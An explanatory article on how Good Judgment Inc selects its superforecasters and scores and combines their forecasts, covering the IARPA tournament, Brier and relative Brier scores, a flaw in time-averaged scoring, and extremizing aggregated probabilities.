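# Good Judgment Inc's professional superforecasters: how they are chosen, how their forecasts are combined and how accurate they are

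## What is the panel, and how are its forecasts scored?

Good Judgment Inc is a US company that sells probability forecasts of political, economic and other public events. The forecasts come from a paid panel whose members the company calls superforecasters, a word it has trademarked. The company's web page *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the panel at nearly 200 people. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers founded the company in 2015, after a research team they led won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The research behind the company's methods is public, but outsiders depend largely on the company's own account of its current practice.

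### What the company sells

Clients seldom bring questions that can be scored. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Steven Rieber, who managed the tournament for the government, gave the example of a US intelligence assessment that "friction" around Taiwan would grow. The word means something to policymakers, but nobody could settle afterwards whether the forecast had come true. So the company's staff break a client's topic into a cluster of narrow questions, each with a closing date and a definite test. On Good Judgment Open, the company's free public forecasting site, one such question was whether a coronavirus variant other than Omicron would make up more than 70% of US cases before 16 April 2023, an arbitrary date that gave the question an end.

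The panel then discusses the questions on a private platform. Good Judgment promises first answers within days and revisions whenever new information justifies them. An algorithm that the company does not disclose combines the individual estimates into one probability, updated daily. Clients follow it on an online dashboard called FutureFirst, which also charts its past values. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* advertises this as a subscription covering questions of broad interest or as custom work on a client's own questions, along with training workshops. Organisations that would rather forecast with their own staff can rent a private version of the platform.

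Good Judgment's clients include multinational banks, government agencies and sports teams, according to a 2022 article by the journalist Alyson Krueger in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. The panel also makes some public forecasts. For *The Economist*'s guide to 2026, its forecasts included the balance of power after the US midterm elections and the chance that two Starship vehicles would transfer fuel in orbit, according to Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026*. Warren Hatch, the chief executive, told Popular Science that the panel adds little where plenty of public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices, or where the outcome depends on classified information.

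Panel members live on six continents, according to Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, a copy of the company's staff page saved in March 2026. Their backgrounds include finance, statistics, intelligence analysis, engineering and city planning, and some have degrees in law, medicine or pharmacology. Hatch was working on Wall Street when he read an earlier book of Tetlock's, volunteered for the tournament and earned an invitation to join the superforecasters in its second year. The company finds new members on Good Judgment Open, where more than 100,000 people forecast and the best can qualify for the panel.

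### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, called its tournament Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* says the aim was to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgments. Five research teams entered. Each recruited its own forecasters, chose its own methods and sent IARPA its combined probabilities at nine every morning. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021) counts about 500 questions over the four years. One was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011, and another was whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014.

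IARPA compared the teams' forecasts with the plain average of a crowd's forecasts. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the agency considered it ambitious to beat that average by 20% in the first year, and raised the target by ten points a year to 50% in the fourth. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, met the fourth-year target by the end of the first year. After two years IARPA dropped the other teams and funded only this one. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the project beat the average of its control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. These are the project's own figures, but IARPA's decision to fund only this team also suggests that it was ahead. Millions of the project's forecasts became public in April 2017 (IARPA, 2017), so outsiders can check the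 analysis.

The project's volunteers were amateurs in geopolitics, but they were not representative of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who met the requirements, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Journalists and publicists have liked to mention two of the volunteers, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, who both appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

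The researchers began the first year by randomly assigning 2,246 volunteers to twelve groups. The groups differed in training (none, or one of two short courses) and in how people worked: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. At the end of the year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each group and put these sixty people, the first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. The project picked a new top 2% each year, so the title was originally a rank among volunteers. The first sixty were closer to 3% of the starting group, and they were not necessarily the best sixty overall because they were chosen by group.

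According to Krueger, the company grew out of requests for forecasts that businesses, especially in finance, began making after the tournament ended and Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* came out. The staff page lists two more co-founders, Terry Murray and David Wayrynen. Tetlock and Mellers have since returned to research and left the daily management to others. Eva Chen, the chief scientist, originally worked for one of the losing teams.

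### The Brier score

The company advertises its forecasts as more accurate than those of every competitor it has met head to head, and any such claim needs a measure of accuracy. The tournament used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the common short form:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

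Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For example, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (a gap of 0.3) and 0.49 if it does not (a gap of 0.7).

Squaring the error penalizes confident misses heavily. It also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to 100%, she scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. If she reports 50%, she scores 0.25 either way. In general, someone who believes p and reports f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p.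 Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The second term comes from real uncertainty about the event, and no choice of f can remove it.

Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. A 70% forecast of "yes" is also a 30% forecast of "no". On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are always equal, so the original score is exactly twice the short version's.

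| Forecast | Short form (0 to 1): event happens | Short form: event does not happen | Original (0 to 2): event happens | Original: event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both versions are in use, often under the same name, and scores on different scales can be compared only after conversion. A score of 0.30 on the original scale is better than 0.20 on the short scale, because it converts to 0.15. Questions with three or more possible answers need the original sum, but some software then halves the result to fit a 0-to-1 range, so readers cannot tell the scale from the type of question.

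Mellers and colleagues used the original scale. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) also uses it and gives some scores for comparison. Spreading the odds evenly over all answers would have scored 0.53 in the tournament's second year, slightly above 0.50 because some questions had more than two answers. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. The best individual that year, a superforecaster named Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

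Scores also depend on when forecasts are made, because forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches. Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, forecasters could revise as often as they liked, and the researchers averaged each person's score over days as well as questions. Mellers and colleagues found that second-year volunteers who worked alone and had no training averaged 0.46 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 for those made in its last. The superforecasters averaged 0.25 and 0.07, so their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as the untrained volunteers' last-week ones. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the forecasts were made.

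A score on one question is even harder to interpret. In September 2011 the project's volunteers were asked to forecast whether a confrontation involving government forces would turn lethal in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 15%, while untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. The stronger groups therefore scored worse on this question, and only an average over many questions showed that they were better.

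### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score mixes two skills, so two forecasters can reach the same score in different ways. One skill is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70 of every 100 events she gives that probability happen, and overconfident if only 55 do. The tournament's volunteers were generally well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident, and they did worst when they claimed certainty. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people who failed to update their forecasts.

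Discrimination, which many papers call resolution, is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. A forecaster discriminates well if she gives high probabilities to the governments that fall and low ones to the governments that survive, even when all her numbers are somewhat too high.

A forecaster needs both good calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She scores 0.21 on the short scale. Ben says 60% before each wet day and 40% before each dry one. He separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, but his probabilities are far too close to 50%, and anyone who took them at face value would prepare for rain on many dry days. He scores 0.16.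 Someone who said 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one would score 0.

The arithmetic behind this splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Computing the parts starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall rate of events, so it grows as the groups' shares differ more. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Variability is the overall rate times one minus that rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calibration error, discrimination and variability are 0, 0 and 0.21 for Ann, and 0.16, 0.21 and 0.21 for Ben.

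Ben's fault is also easier to correct. Anyone who noticed his habit could change his 60% forecasts to 100% and his 40% forecasts to 0%, but no adjustment to Ann's constant 30% would show which days will be wet. Discrimination alone is not enough, however, because it doesn't measure whether the higher forecasts come before wet days or dry ones. If Ben had said 40% before wet days and 60% before dry ones, his discrimination would still be 0.21, but his calibration error would rise to 0.36 and his score would rise too.

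Variability has nothing to do with skill. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. A forecaster who mostly answers near-certain questions will therefore earn a low Brier score without being especially good, and two forecasters' raw scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions over the same period. In the tournament's second year, the superforecasters beat trained volunteers in ordinary teams on both calibration and discrimination, and the researchers attributed a large part of the superforecasters' accuracy to discrimination.

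## How are members chosen and kept?

The panel began with alumni of the Good Judgment Project, whom the company invited when it launched. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that some of them went on to work with it. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), they had earned the title of superforecaster solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. Hatch told Popular Science that he earned the title by imitating the best forecasters, which meant forecasting more often, explaining his reasoning in comments and revising his numbers when news came in.

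Since then the company has recruited from Good Judgment Open. It set out its terms on a web page called *How to become a Superforecaster*. By August 2025 a commenter had copied the terms into *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, a question that the pseudonymous user Bayesian posted on the play-money prediction site Manifold. The company may have changed them since.

According to that text, the company looks each autumn for candidates who have forecast on at least 100 Good Judgment Open questions, over any number of years. It considers many measures but looks most closely at average accuracy per closed question. It also weighs the quality of candidates' comments, because clients want to understand the reasons behind a forecast, and their collegiality, because members work in teams. People who consistently beat the crowd become eligible for the annual selection, which may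 lead to a trial engagement. Those who complete three months' probation become full members.

The terms set no numerical bar for accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) write in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the company draws on the top 2% of the site's forecasters, which was the project's old rule. But 2% of more than 100,000 users would be over 2,000 people, ten times the size of the panel, so the 100-question minimum and the other tests must exclude many of them. One commenter on Manifold complained that the process leaves much room for subjective judgment, which seems right. The three-month probation probably tests diligence and teamwork more than accuracy, because the median tournament question stayed open for 81 days, and a newcomer would see few questions of that length resolve in that time.

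### The relative Brier score

Good Judgment Open measures accuracy with a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's on the same question. The site calculates a Brier score for each day she has a forecast in place. A forecast stands until she changes it, and the days before her first forecast don't count. The site averages her daily scores, then subtracts the average of the crowd's daily median scores over the same days. It multiplies the difference by her participation rate, which is the share of the question's life for which she had a forecast in place. A negative score is better than the crowd's.

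Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within ten days, and she does not. Clara joins on the third day and forecasts 30%. Four other people forecast 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. On the short scale, the five scores that day are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, so the crowd's median score is 0.16 and Clara's score is 0.09. On the seventh day she cuts her forecast to 10%, and by then the median forecast has fallen to 20%.

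| Days | Clara's forecast | Clara's daily score | Crowd's median daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | none | not counted |
| 3–6 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 7–10 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Clara's average is 0.05 and the crowd's is 0.10, so the difference is −0.05. She took part on eight of the ten days, so her relative score is 0.8 × −0.05 = −0.04.

A relative score is fairer than a raw one because people on the site choose their own questions. Someone who scores 0.20 on hard questions where the crowd scores 0.25 has shown more skill than someone who sticks to near-certain questions and hardly beats a crowd that also finds them easy. Raw averages also discourage people from taking on hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who averages 0.16 on the short scale should expect to worsen her average by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%,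 even if she knows that probability exactly.

The relative score weakens this incentive without removing it. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, her forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or better, so this perfect answer would worsen such a forecaster's average. An ambitious candidate therefore does best to look for questions on which the crowd seems wrong. Finding such questions is a useful skill, but it is not quite the panel's job, since clients choose the panel's questions.

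According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the project instead filled in missing scores. A volunteer who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same experimental group, and one who joined late received the group's median for the days missed. Everyone's total therefore covered the same questions.

### Skill or luck?

Any contest with enough entrants produces impressive winners, even if nobody has any skill. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, at least one will probably get all ten right. On the next ten flips, that person can expect to get about five right. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean. The more luck contributed to the first result, the further the winners fall. The way to test a selection method is therefore to see how the winners do on new questions.

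The project's superforecasters passed that test. Mellers and colleagues' 2015 paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions for two years running, even though regression to the mean would normally lead to a decline. According to Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if rankings were pure luck.

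The 70% reflects more than individual skill, because the superforecasters worked in elite teams. The 2015 paper concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". People who worked alone throughout are better evidence of how much of a person's accuracy lasts without a team's help.

Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions each of 515 project volunteers had answered into two halves and compared the volunteer's accuracy on each. Every volunteer had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions, and the average was 43 questions. Accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Luck on particular questions can't explain a correlation that high.

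Skill is less stable over time than across questions. Volunteers' leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among volunteers who traded in the project's prediction markets, where rank depended on earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

By a rough calculation, these correlations are too low to account for the 70% on their own. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 between seasons means that about one in seven of the top 2% will reach the top 2% again. Even a correlation of 0.74 would bring back only about one in three. The superforecasters' teams and the extra motivation that came with the title probably did a good deal to help them stay at the top. The comparison is loose because the project ranked people within groups and real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly.

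Effort is part of what persists in a forecaster. How often volunteers updated their forecasts was almost perfectly consistent across questions, with a correlation of 0.98. The accuracy of their last forecasts on a question was also more consistent (0.83) than the accuracy of their first (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest this may reflect a lasting habit of updating. A company that hires on past accuracy is therefore partly hiring people who keep checking the news, and some of them may stop when their circumstances change.

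Results from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, support this. In a similar comparison of two sets of questions, the correlation was 0.36 among 326 people who signed up on the open web and 0.54 among 547 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

### How much evidence is enough?

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise anyone with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%. The company's minimum is also 100 questions, but candidates may answer them over several years, and older results are a weaker guide to current skill.

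Much shorter records are unreliable. On Good Judgment Open, one of the project's superforecasters told newcomers that the site's leaderboards put too much weight on luck, and that many beginners were beating experienced superforecasters, including the one writing. Contests with few questions also reward people who gamble. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest between a forecaster who knew the true odds and 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her answers. With more than about ten questions, the benefit of distorting one answer mostly disappeared. The simulations used another site's scoring formula, but the same should hold for a 2% cut-off, and 100 questions are good protection against such gambling.

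None of the measures that Atanasov and Himmelstein tested in the volunteers' data predicted accuracy better than a track record. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. Where a measure was calculated from forecasts, accuracy was assessed on separate questions.

| Measure | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
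| Making small changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

The results support the company's decision to recruit on performance instead of credentials. Kokotajlo also puts past performance in the same broad domain first among the things associated with good forecasting. How close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's predicts accuracy surprisingly well, and it can be measured before any question closes. But a recruiter who relied on it would tend to pass over accurate people with unusual views, who may be the people a panel most needs.

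Good comments are useful to clients and may also help predict a forecaster's accuracy. In research that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who compared a question with similar past cases tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 in two studies. Those who wrote longer explanations did slightly better, and those who wrote more about the future did slightly worse. These links are too weak for comments to replace a track record, but they give the comment test some support against the complaint that it is subjective.

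### Can the scoring reward dishonesty?

The Brier score on a single forecast rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, but Sempere and Lawsen point out that averaging the score over days can remove this incentive when a question closes as soon as the event happens.

In their example, a question is due to stay open for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event will happen in two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all. A forecaster reports some probability x for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other fifty. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks are her whole record, so her score is (1 − x)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2 of her 52 weeks, and her score is (2/52) × x². Before she knows the outcome, she can therefore expect:

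Expected score = 0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²

If she honestly reports 10%, her expected score is 0.081. Her best expected score is 0.026, which she gets by reporting 74%. Fifty weeks of correct zeros reduce the average penalty for a forecast that was too high, but not for one that was too low. Scoring her relative to the crowd doesn't change which report is best for her, because the crowd's score is the same whatever she reports.

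More generally, if the event has probability t and the early period is a share s of the question's full length, the best report is t / (t + (1 − t) × s). For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, which doesn't follow from their formula. They propose weighting a question that closes early by the share of its planned length that has passed. In the earlier example, the first two weeks would then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happened in them, and the best report would be the forecaster's true estimate, 10%.

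Sempere and Lawsen call the incentive large on questions like this one, and such questions are common, such as whether a leader will leave office or whether two companies will announce a deal. Their real example is a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by 23 April 2021. The crowd's probability was very high at the beginning, which is consistent with the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen don't believe that people inflated their forecasts deliberately, though forecasters may learn the habit because it improves their scores. A single question is weak evidence, since the crowd may simply have overestimated the chance that he would go.

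Sempere and Lawsen were less worried about the project's published findings. The same flaw could have made extremizing, the practice of moving a combined forecast away from 50%, look more useful than it is. They were unsure how much, but guessed the effect was small. They also thought the project would have won the tournament without any advantage from the flaw.

When Sempere and Lawsen contacted the company, it replied that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the matter with IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that the panel's private platform uses a proper scoring rule. If so, the flaw affects who gets onto the panel more than what members forecast once they are there. Some candidates may rank higher partly because they started with high probabilities on questions that could close early, though Sempere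 and Lawsen did not measure how often this changes who ranks highest.

Competition for rank also discourages forecasters from sharing useful facts, because doing so helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be one reason most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. The company also judges candidates on comment quality and collegiality, which gives them a reason to share what they know.

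### Staying on the panel

Much less information is available about what happens after admission. Good Judgment's page about the superforecasters gives the size of the panel, but not members' pay or hours, the number who leave each year, or the share who remain from the original project. Luckbox says only that "some" remain, which is too vague to estimate the share.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* describes 50 people in another programme who were paid monthly and spent at least ten hours a month forecasting. Most had qualified by taking part extensively and scoring well on at least ten questions, a much lower requirement than the company's. The company's arrangements may be quite different.

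The project selected superforecasters each year, and those whose accuracy slipped could lose the title. The company's admission terms, as copied in 2025, describe how to join but do not mention any later review of members. The company can score members on its private platform and could drop those whose accuracy declines. Whether it does so matters because the correlation between one season's ranks and the next is roughly 0.45, so a strong record from several years ago is limited evidence of skill today.

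## How do many forecasts become one number?

Shortly before the new US administration took office in January 2025, the company's clients were asking about tariffs. Some tariffs were almost certain, so the useful question was which ones. Hatch, the chief executive, said in Lynn Thoman's podcast interview *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting* that the forecasters put the chance of a blanket tariff at about 10%. Tariffs on particular countries and types of goods seemed more likely, and the company was just starting to ask about those.

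Staff have to word such questions carefully. They must decide, for example, whether a tariff with a few exemptions still counts as a blanket tariff. Hatch's example of a bad question is one the government asked in the tournament, about whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. Somebody put a golden shovel in the ground but little else happened, so forecasters could reasonably disagree about the answer. The head of the company's question team, who trained as a lawyer, now adds terms to each question, "almost like a little contract", that cover how it will resolve in different circumstances. Hatch said that almost none of that year's questions had failed.

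Panel members then start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. They adjust it for the details of the case, post a forecast with an explanation, read other members' comments and update their forecast. Hatch said that most attempts to use the wisdom of crowds stop after averaging everyone's first answers, whereas the company starts there. Along with the daily combined forecast, Good Judgment can send clients periodic summaries of the members' arguments.

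### What discussion adds and risks

According to the paper *Crowd Prediction Systems*, combining forecasts helps because people know different things and their random errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less when people make the same mistakes. Discussion can therefore hurt accuracy as well as help it, because it can spread mistakes through the group as easily as facts.

Hatch told Aviva Investors in 2020 that when one member finds a useful fact and shares it, the others can spend their time looking for something else. Traders in a prediction market have a reason to hide what they know, or even to mislead people.

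The main risk Hatch mentioned was anchoring, in which people move towards the view of whoever has the highest status. The company's platform hides members' identities from each other to prevent this. Members also don't have to agree, and Hatch said that an eccentric forecast does no harm because it doesn't affect the median, the middle forecast when they are ranked. If five members say 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 60%, the median is 10%, while the mean is 19%. The drawback is that if the member at 60% is right, her forecast still has no effect on the median unless her comments persuade the others to change theirs.

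The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams. It warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared people's forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question resolved. On the short Brier scale, untrained people averaged 0.22 alone and 0.18 in teams, over 87 questions. People who had taken the project's short course in probability averaged 0.19 alone and 0.14 in teams, over 191 questions.

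Random assignment makes this good evidence that the teams caused the improvement. But the experiment tested teamwork and the warnings together, so it can't show how much the warnings contributed, and it didn't test the anonymity that the company now relies on. The scores also measure the average accuracy of individual forecasts, not the accuracy of a combined forecast. Averaging the forecasts of people working alone would have cancelled some of the errors that teammates corrected in each other, so the benefit to a combined forecast may be smaller.

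The project's elite teams of about twelve did much better still. Barbara Mellers told Luckbox that choosing the superforecasters and putting them together was "our best, strongest intervention". They shared articles, corrected each other's mistakes and debated their reasoning in chat rooms. On 140 questions, superforecasters averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for trained people in ordinary teams. The superforecasters had earned their places rather than being randomly assigned, so the difference reflects both the effect of working in an elite team and the selection of better forecasters.

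Teams are not clearly better than prediction markets in general. Hatch said that teams do better most of the time, but that markets tend to have an edge in the last weeks before a question resolves. Tetlock said in 2015 that the project's ordinary teams and its markets had mostly done about equally well, and that the superforecaster teams were well ahead of both.

### Bias, information and noise

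Satopää and colleagues also tried to work out why some groups did better. They separated three influences on accuracy, which they illustrated with coin tosses. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks people for the probability of two heads. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%.

A person who sees the first of two coin tosses should put the chance of two heads at 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts vary with the outcome because she has information about it. A person who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. He is biased because his forecasts are too high on average. A third person sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. She also says 50% or 0%, but her variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

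Real forecasters don't reveal which tosses they saw, so the researchers used a statistical model. In the model, all the evidence about an event adds up to a hidden total, Z, and the event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of that total, X, which she turns into a probability. Then:

Bias = average of X − average of Z

Information = covariance of X and Z

Noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

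Variance measures how much a quantity varies, and covariance how much two quantities vary together. The model fixes the variance of Z at 1, so information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything). It takes many forecasts on many questions to tell whether errors are bias or noise.

The researchers worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. On the 140 questions, they estimated information at 0.32 and noise at 1.02 for untrained people working alone, and information at 0.60 and noise at 0.28 for superforecasters. These estimates imply that the untrained people gave change an average probability of about 37% and the superforecasters about 21%, when the true rate was about 20%. Someone who knew that rate and answered 20% to every question would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained people's 0.19.

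The three influences interact, which makes it hard to divide an improvement among them. For example, the benefit of removing noise depends on how much bias remains. The researchers therefore changed the three in each of the six possible orders and averaged the results. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the first group's score, as predicted by the model.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
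|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people: alone, then in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained people: alone, then in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained ordinary teams, then superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained people alone, then superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Less noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage in both comparisons. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier work had stressed the superforecasters' skill at spotting subtle clues. They had designed the training to reduce bias, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Of the interventions they studied, only teamwork clearly reduced bias.

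The exact shares depend on the model, which doesn't fit perfectly. Its percentages imply a predicted score of about 0.25 for untrained people on the 140 questions, well above their actual 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that some of what they call noise could be systematic error that the model did not capture, although it recovered the right values reasonably well in simulations.

The company's web page *Want better forecasting?* attributes the superforecasters' low noise to a disciplined process. That may be partly right, but people with very noisy forecasts were unlikely to reach the top 2%. The study can't separate what the superforecasters learned to do from what the project selected them for.

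Satopää and colleagues also found that in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because their average forecast fell below the true rate of change. They suspect that some were taking risks to finish first. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will usually improve her score slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.000025. But she gets a larger penalty when the event does happen, and over many questions the habit worsens her average score by about 0.002. It may still make sense for someone who only cares about finishing first. The researchers could not confirm this explanation, and whether it applies to the panel depends on how the company rewards its members.

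### The project's recipe

The project's published method for combining forecasts first favoured recent ones, because a forecast made two months ago doesn't reflect later news. It then gave some forecasters more weight than others. According to Kokotajlo, the weights depended on forecasters' track records and how often they updated, though Tetlock mentions intelligence and open-mindedness instead in one set of slides. The project then averaged the weighted forecasts and extremized the result, moving it away from 50%.

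Suppose four people forecast the same event. The best forecaster says 80% and two others say 60% and 50%. The fourth said 30% two months ago and hasn't been back. With invented weights, the steps look like this:

| Step | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average all four forecasts | 55% |
| Drop the old forecast | 63% |
| Count the best forecaster three times | 70% |
| Extremize with a = 2 | 84% |

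The last step uses this formula:

p' = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the average forecast, p' is the extremized forecast, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. If a is above 1, forecasts above 50% rise, forecasts below 50% fall, and 50% stays where it is. For p = 0.70, a = 1.2 gives about 0.73. With a = 2, the calculation is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

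The formula is simpler in odds because extremizing raises the odds to the power a, as the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* explains. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, which is again about 84%.

Whether this improves the Brier score depends on how often such events happen. The penalty is a squared distance, so the better forecast in the long run is the one closer to the true frequency. The midpoint between 70% and 84% is about 77%, so moving from 70% to 84% improves the expected score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. If they happen 70% of the time, the move worsens the expected score by 0.021. The smaller move to 73% improves the expected score if they happen more than about 72% of the time.

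### Why extremizing can help

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) use another coin example to explain the case for reporting more confidence than the average forecaster has. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two people estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each person correctly says 2/3.

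If both saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, each head doubles the odds, taking them from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. The average is 2/3 in both cases. Each person is right to be cautious given what she knows, but in the second case the average is too cautious because it doesn't reflect that the two people hold separate pieces of evidence. Extremizing with a = 2 corrects this exactly. With ten people and ten separate flips, the right value of a would be 10.

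The forecasts alone don't show which case applies, so anyone choosing *a* has to judge how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) presents a more general model with an "oracle" who knows everything that anyone in the group knows. Matching the oracle's forecast typically takes more extremizing when the group knows more in total and when its members' knowledge overlaps less.

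Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason, which is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 97% can be at most three points too high but can be much further too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Baron and colleagues note that this doesn't happen to the median.

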